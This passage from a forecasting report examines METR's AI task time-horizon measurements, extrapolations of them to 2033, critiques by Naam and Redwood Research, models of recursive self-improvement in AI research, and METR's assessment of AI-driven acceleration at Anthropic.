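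The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

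Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Every doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor, which is why the curve is smooth when plotted against the logarithm of length.

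To find the horizon for any other success rate, METR solves the formula for *t*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For 80%, this gives *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which can be much shorter than the 50% horizon *h*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives first estimates for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which imply a *β* of about 0.58. The same curve would put its 95% horizon below two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

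The 80% horizon is more relevant to the broad automation claim because the test of desk work proposed earlier requires acceptable output in at least four of five attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of success on a task would meet that requirement only 19% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would meet it 74% of the time.

### The estimates and their growth

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
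|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 revision, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. They predate a March correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview later reached a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, though METR warned that measurements at that level are noisy. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours.

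The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for those models. To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 usually failed only a few. People had also completed timed runs of only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the task suite. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. The doubling time on the longer suite is about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth each year. Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months. METR's January revision gave 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

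The choice of tasks affects these rates as well as the horizons themselves. When METR changed its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. Over seven years, that 20-day difference adds more than five doublings and makes the final horizon about 40 times longer.

Errors in the latest horizon matter much less for 2033. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR reports that excluding tasks with public descriptions cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. METR also tried replacing the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled.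 Yet even if the true horizon is half the published one, a forecast that assumes the horizon doubles every 3.6 months is off by only 3.6 months.

### Working the extrapolation

If the 50% horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will double 12 times in the 84 months to the end of 2033. That would multiply it by 4,096, to 65,536 hours, or about 33 working years of about 2,000 hours each. The 16-hour starting point is probably too low, since METR tested Mythos Preview in the spring, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

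| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2033 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 | 33 working years |
| 3.6 months in 2027, then 7 months | 13.6 | 100 working years |
| 4 months | 21 | 17,000 working years |
| 3.6 months | 23.3 | 85,000 working years |
| 89 days, the rate since 2024 | 28.7 | 3.6 million working years |

The second row shows what would happen if recent growth proved temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Companies can quickly increase a small part of their budget, but once that part is large, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

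Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

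The horizons in the table stop corresponding to any human task well before 2033. A horizon is the time one skilled person would need to do a task, and 85,000 years is far longer than anyone's working life. A company of 1,000 people would take 85 years to do that much work, and its customers, tools and aims would change over that time, so it would not be doing a single task. METR could not check such long horizons either. Before November, its longest task took people less than 30 hours, and even the slow trend leads to a task more than 2,000 times as long.

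At the 3.6-month rate, the horizon passes a 40-year career in about September 2030. The trend is more useful for tasks short enough for people to time. The horizon reaches a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, at the start of 2028 at the fast rate and in December 2028 at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Why a long horizon is neither broad nor superhuman

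A model can have a very long horizon without being brilliant. Suppose it makes mistakes at random, and any uncaught mistake ruins the task. A horizon of 16 hours then corresponds to one uncaught mistake in about 23 hours of work, and a horizon of 33 years to one in about 47 years. To get from one to the other, the model has to become much better at noticing and repairing its mistakes, but it doesn't need better ideas than a competent engineer has.

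If a model could recover from every mistake, its horizon would be infinite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that, for this reason, each doubling eventually becomes easier than the one before. Horizons would then grow faster than exponentially, and the largest numbers in the table could be too low, though they would still mostly measure persistence.

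METR also bases its pass mark on human performance. On most of the longer tasks, a model passes if it reaches the target score the human participants were aiming for. On the eight-hour research tasks, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model gets no extra credit for exceeding those scores, so a longer horizon shows that AI can match skilled professionals on longer tasks.

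An AI that finished 33 years of an engineer's work in a week could produce results that no human team could match by the same deadline, at least where progress comes mainly from a great deal of competent work, as in writing an operating system. An extremely long task horizon is therefore some evidence of superhuman capability in such fields, but much weaker evidence in fields that depend on choosing the right question.

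We can also infer little from the horizon about work unlike the tasks in the suite, such as operating a computer by sight, where METR found far shorter horizons. Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require efficient use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

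Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that Witkin's objection applies more to the length of the horizon than to its growth. The test isn't conclusive, because a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise cautions that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

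### Where longer tasks are not much harder

The method assumes that AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. This holds in METR's software suite but not on the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancers and found that each model's success rate was flat or slightly higher on longer projects. It concluded that time horizons fit the data poorly and decided to keep reporting the automation rate.

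The reason is that the projects involve different types of work. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a skilled professional, but current AI cannot do it reliably. A digital illustration may take a person many hours and a model a few minutes. In such a mixture, the type of work can matter so much more than the length that success no longer falls as projects get longer. If success rises with length, the formula gives the wrong kind of answer, because the model would succeed more than half the time only on projects *longer* than its horizon.

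The MIT study of text-based tasks is an intermediate case, in which the models' success rate falls by only six to seven percentage points when a task takes people ten times as long. On the METR curve for Opus 4.5, a tenfold increase in task length from the 50% horizon lowers success from 50% to 21%. The MIT study's short, self-contained scenarios probably explain some of the difference, because a job that takes a person all day was not necessarily much longer for the model.

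A slope this shallow makes the 50% horizon almost meaningless. If a model succeeds on 70% of 1.5-hour tasks and its success rate falls by 6.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in length, it reaches 50% after 20 / 6.5, or about 3.08, tenfold increases. Since 10^3.08 is about 1,200, a straight-line extrapolation gives a 50% horizon near 1,800 hours, almost a working year.

No task in the study was close to a year long, and a year's work could not be described in a 150-word scenario. The result is also very sensitive to the slope. It is about 1,100 hours if the success rate falls seven points per tenfold increase in task length, and 3,200 if it falls six. The same line puts the 80% horizon at under three minutes. Depending on the success rate chosen, one could honestly report that this model handles year-long tasks or three-minute tasks, but either number would be less informative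 than the original 70%.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's November report on its internal use of AI covers real work in which task length clearly affects success. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate at which the company's agents succeeded without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by 11 points, a larger drop than the MIT study found for a tenfold increase.

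Success rates differ even more between kinds of work. The rates given earlier ranged from 25% to 79%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The kind of task is therefore a better predictor of whether an agent at OpenAI will succeed than whether the task takes three hours or six.

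Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two task-length groups gives a rough time horizon for real work. The calculation below assigns each group the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A two-parameter curve can fit any two points exactly, so this calculation can't show whether the curve is right. The 80% horizons are also far below the two-hour minimum of the data. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could make progress look faster or slower than it was. For instance, if they delegated harder work as agents improved, the rates would understate the improvement.

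Still, the table shows how much the forecast can depend on the required reliability. If both rates continued for another 84 months, the 50% horizon would exceed 120 working years, while the 80% horizon would be about six hours. Most forecasters would doubt that one system could have both. But an AI that does well on tasks of up to six hours and fails unpredictably on longer ones would have to be used very differently from one that could work alone for decades.

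### Naam's argument and the replies

Naam argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks imply. He bases this on the data from OpenAI and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. He finds that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also says that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply.

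The benchmark horizons in this comparison are themselves extrapolated. Naam infers them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points, and gets six to nine hours for the current systems he considers. If the rule doesn't hold for the newest models, the real gap could be several times smaller or larger.

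Some of the gap arises because METR times people who know their field but not the particular project, whereas an OpenAI researcher estimates how long a task would take someone who works there. Kwa and colleagues compared the two kinds of worker on METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as its maintainers did. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. Dividing Naam's 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of about two to seven unexplained, so familiarity could account for most of the gap.

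This explanation does little to support the broad automation claim. An employer considering replacing an experienced employee cares how long tasks take that employee. A horizon of 16 hours for a newcomer may be only one to three hours for someone who knows the project.

Researchers also give agents vague or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for these problems, and he says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Whether a forecaster should make this adjustment depends on the question. Failure on a task that nobody could complete is not evidence about AI ability. But a good colleague would ask what a vague request meant or work it out from the context, and an AI that cannot do so has failed at part of the job.

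Exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, and for 2033 this is the most important reply to Naam's criticism. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and about three years if they double every seven. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. If real horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, the gap pushes the forecast date back by a few years, still well within the seven-year window.

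That reply assumes the two rates are equal, which Naam disputes. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either view. The five-month doubling time at 50% success is not far behind the benchmark trend, but the 19-month doubling time at 80% supports Naam. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to settle the disagreement. Another two years of the same series would be much more informative, especially if OpenAI kept a fixed sample of tasks and also reported success on short ones.

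### Easily checked software and everything else

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, attributes part of the variation to how easily an AI can check its own work. In a post from spring 2026, it estimated the best public models' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. The estimate was between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's suite.

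The AI first writes tests for the program it has to build, then keeps changing the program to pass more of them. A bad decision does little harm because a failing test exposes it. On other tasks, the AI may build on a mistake without noticing it. Redwood's author tried the AI on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. It completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code was low-quality. The author spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start and occasionally had to tell the AI to keep going.

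The same set-up made much less progress on a research problem that people had already worked on heavily. The AI made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and just over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and at deciding which deserved more time, and it mostly made small adjustments.

Redwood distinguishes tasks that the AI can check while it works from tasks that only its developer can check during training. It thinks the gap between these two kinds is much larger than the gap between the second kind and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, paying experts to grade practice work would help AI improve at judgement tasks but would not give it the very long horizons it has on testable code, because the experts would not be there to correct it on the job.

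Redwood also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with Naam's factor of 33, though the two estimates use different success rates and Redwood made its estimate before OpenAI published its figures. The calculation above gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes at OpenAI in March, about seven times shorter than the six hours or so on METR's suite for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from the previous December. That ratio falls between Redwood's estimate and Naam's.

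| Kind of work | How success changes with length | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software, Redwood Research | Falls slowly at 50% reliability; the 90% horizon is much shorter | A month to several years, spring 2026 |
| METR's software suite | Falls steadily | 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Falls, but varies more by kind of work | About 2.2 hours, October 2026, from two length groups |
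| Text-based tasks, MIT study | Falls very slowly | About 1,800 hours on a straight line, far outside the data |
| Freelance projects, Remote Labor Index | Flat or slightly rising | None |

A forecaster can extend a trend separately for each kind of work that has one, but shouldn't apply the longest horizon to other kinds of work. Redwood expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would reach years or decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Even if that turns out to be right, it would be weak evidence of how well AI can handle a sales plan or a dispute with a supplier. No test suite can catch mistakes in that work within seconds, and the customer may not complain for months.

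## Whether automated AI research leads to superhuman capability

Extending any of these trends to 2033 assumes that companies will keep improving AI at a rate that past data can predict. That rate could rise if AI took over the work of improving AI. AI research differs from other work, such as bookkeeping, because it produces better AI, which can then do the next round of research. Broad automation might in this way lead to superhuman capability, as systems that had only matched ordinary professionals came to exceed the best ones.

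MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that automated AI research leads to superhuman capability because it greatly increases the amount of research done. They say that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. AI's growth hardly affects the total while its share is tiny, but once that share rivals the human one, total effort grows almost as fast as AI's does. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research has features of both groups, because writing the code for an experiment is quick but running it can take weeks on scarce hardware.

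### From coder to superhuman system

The AI Futures Project's model places the milestones defined earlier in sequence, from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, then to AI that dominates top experts in all white-collar work, and finally to superintelligence. Each step requires something the previous one does not guarantee.

| Step | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
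| Today's agents to Automated Coder | Agents that pass software tests can also work reliably on a company's own code | Agents keep failing unpredictably on long or unfamiliar jobs |
| Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | AI learns to choose and interpret experiments, or makes up for poor choices by running many more | Judgement improves slowly, or experiments wait for computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to general superhuman system | Better AI research produces skill in fields such as law, medicine and diplomacy | Those fields need data or feedback that faster research cannot supply |

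The long task horizons on easily checked software support the first step, but the evidence for the second is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and deciding what to do next in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth starting. As described earlier, AI also designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

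The third step has the least evidence behind it, and the superhuman claim depends on it most. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole chain by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. For example, a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by 2033, a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher follows in time, and a 50% chance that a general superhuman system follows from that give the whole chain a probability of about 32%. The superhuman claim could be somewhat more likely than that, because people might also reach the same result at an ordinary pace.

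### How much faster research becomes

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a research project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes eight days and the other work still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

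| Share of work made faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

The table shows why an Automated Coder might not quickly lead to anything else. Making AI a hundred times faster at tasks it already does helps much less than extending it to tasks it can't yet do. In the example, the 20 days of work that AI doesn't speed up grow from 20% of the project to 71% once AI is used.

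The formula is too pessimistic in assuming a fixed plan of work. If code takes almost no time to write, researchers can test ideas they would once have skipped, or write more careful software that wastes less computing time. The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because AI progress depends on computing power as well as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training computation grows about 4.5 times a year and that training algorithms improve about three times a year. Measured in logarithms, algorithms contribute about 42% of the combined growth. If research made that part 3.6 times faster and computing power grew as before, overall progress would be only about 2.1 times faster.

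### When acceleration sustains itself

A single speed-up, however large, does not produce an ever-rising rate of progress. For that, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* determines how much discovery speeds up when effort increases, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

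Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). If *R* stays constant and *β* is positive, growth slows as *A* rises. But if AI does the research, *R* may rise too. In the simplest case, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ* − *β*). This increases with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that *λ*/*β* exceeds 1.

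For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months, and infinitely many would fit into less than four years. Real progress would hit some limit long before then, but efficiency could improve a great deal first. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months.

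Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from past growth rates. When *A* grows at a steady rate, *R*^*λ* and *A*^*β* must grow equally fast, so *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual increase for both, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the boundary.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

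The simple condition assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two quantities that people can try to measure. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculate that each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. By this standard, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research 15% more productive.

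Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded, but they think the engineers very likely exaggerated. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

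The conclusion is less secure than it looks from the gap between 9% and 15%, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates of this collected in the paper differ widely. The last column below shows the result of the calculation for four of these estimates, with everything else kept the same.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | *λ*/*β* | Productivity gain needed per index point |
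|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times, the paper's choice | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At ten times a year, the threshold falls below the estimated 9%. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort is probably now growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, *λ*/*β* is lower than the paper's assumed value. On present data, "not yet" is more likely than not, but a forecaster shouldn't treat that answer as a measurement.

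The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest gain could be larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model in October rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, a five-point gain doubles productivity, so if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, these ratings would meet the condition if taken literally. There are good reasons not to take them literally, as METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing in a May review of an Anthropic risk report.

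### Computing power and other omissions

The equation's most serious omission is computing power. It treats research effort as one quantity, but an AI company needs people or AI agents to think of experiments and computers to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. If agents can propose ten times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, the speedup in progress may be much closer to twofold than tenfold.

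How much closer automated AI research brings us to superhuman capability depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A very good researcher might learn from one small test what a mediocre one learns from five large ones. An attempt to use companies' spending to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive, so perhaps the most important number in the debate is still unknown.

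Computing power also limits how much a good idea can improve capability. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is the computing power used in training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the company has more computing power. Developers may have favoured methods that work at large scale simply because they expected computing power to keep growing. If so, they might find different methods once it stopped.

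AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Once AI has made such gains, the parts it can't improve limit overall progress, as the other 20 days do in the research project. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which for a year or so would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

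They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research, so AI could improve faster and faster at coding, mathematics and optimisation while improving slowly at jobs where nobody can quickly check the result. The second step of the AI Futures chain would then succeed but the third would fail, and the superhuman claim would be false even though progress had accelerated.

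The condition is too strict because it leaves out the money that better AI earns, much of which companies spend on more computers and data. This feedback loop is slower than the one through algorithms, but it could sustain an acceleration that algorithms alone would not. Limits on electricity or capital could hold it back, and so could local opposition. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

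### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best available evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, says METR saw benchmark scores and sample tasks for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

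On 15 October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that is easy to confuse with this one. It gives six METR employees company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also lets METR publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, which the November assessment did not.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rough doubling mentioned earlier was METR's overall judgement, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot reproduce it from public scores.

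Both figures apply only to well-specified tasks. AP reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier ones. This limit matters more for the superhuman claim than the width of the confidence interval, because even a precise estimate of 1.9 would describe the kind of ability on which AI was already strongest.

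METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and called that number very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so using AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

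This is much less than the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the speed-up formula shows how both figures could be right. If AI made some of the work 12 times faster and did not change the rest, an overall speed-up of 1.6 means that AI affected about 41% of what determines progress. Even infinitely fast AI on the same work would then raise the overall speed-up only to 1.7. If staff are really three times as productive, the affected share is 57% and the limit is 2.3. METR considers the staff's answers very weak evidence because they gave them in informal polls with little thought. Under either assumption, though, much faster progress would require AI to take on work that people still do.

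Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic was therefore still some way from a Superhuman AI Researcher in October. METR had warned in May that acceleration could become substantial well before full automation, and its findings now suggest that this has happened.

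METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Anthropic redacted this analysis, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, though Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

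METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and listed possible errors in both directions. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's summary, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and some growth rates had recently risen again. But Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam similarly objects that much of the speed-up visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

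### Spending as a rival explanation

Naam reports a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. In the equation, a company can raise *R* by hiring more people and buying more computers. Progress then speeds up without any feedback from AI, and it slows again when the budget stops growing so fast.

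METR's evidence resolves only part of this. Ruling out training computation still leaves staff, purchased data and the computing power used for experiments as possible causes. METR saw records of these and still gave AI most of the credit, but also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The public version omits most of the evidence that would show how METR separated the causes.

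The two explanations also overlap. An economist would count the money Anthropic spends on running Claude as a research assistant as an input, while METR would count it as a use of AI. If Anthropic bought ten times as much of this labour because a better model made it worth buying, both descriptions would be correct. A comparison that held spending constant and changed only the model would separate the two explanations, but nobody has published one.

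METR's estimate also doesn't contradict the September paper, whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. The estimate is of Anthropic's current pace, while the paper is about whether each gain in capability produces a large enough further gain. A doubling of the pace is equally compatible with a one-time boost that is mostly over and with the early part of a much larger acceleration, and the two would look alike in a single year of data.

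Those who expect the larger acceleration point to errors in recent forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. Such errors are a reason to widen a forecast and move it earlier, but they don't show that the remaining human work will be as easy to automate as coding was.

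### Signs that the chain is working or has stalled

| What to observe | Chain operating | Stalled at broad automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while growth in spending stays the same | Keeps rising, for example from twice the old rate to three or four times | Settles near twice the old rate, or falls back |
| Research done without people | AI chooses experiments and makes the main advances in training | AI writes nearly all the code, but people still choose what to try |
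| Productivity gained per index point | Above the threshold in controlled trials, for several models in a row | Below it, or shrinking with each model |
| Experiments | AI learns more from the same amount of computing power | Agents wait for computers, and progress follows the supply of chips |
| Fields far from AI research | Judgement improves soon after, without special training | Gains stay in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check |

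Anthropic already publishes something close to the second row. It rates its research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated these figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But a person still supervises the work that Claude leads, so Claude's share could reach 100% while people still made the most important decisions. The first work to reach AL5, and whether it includes choosing research directions, will be more informative than a further rise in Claude's share.

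The fourth row requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and computing power. Varying AI labour instead of human labour could cut the cost, they suggest. If teams with ten times as many agents and the same computers achieve only slightly more, the chain has probably stalled at the second step. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

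A company could satisfy the first four rows and fail the fifth. Its AI would be superhuman at AI research and perhaps at mathematics, and its models would improve on graded tasks every month, but the best lawyers and diplomats would still do better work than any of them. The company might well still be able to automate most desk tasks. The secret judgement tasks proposed earlier would be the best way to detect this situation. If AI's win rate on them stayed flat for two years while AI research became several times faster, a forecaster should lower the probability that the third step will happen by 2033.

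## What jobs, revenue and adoption figures can show

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence about research inside AI companies, but figures on employment, business use of AI and revenue are public or soon reach the press. These figures reflect what employers and customers have done, so they may not change until years after AI becomes able to do the work.

### From an automatable task to a job statistic

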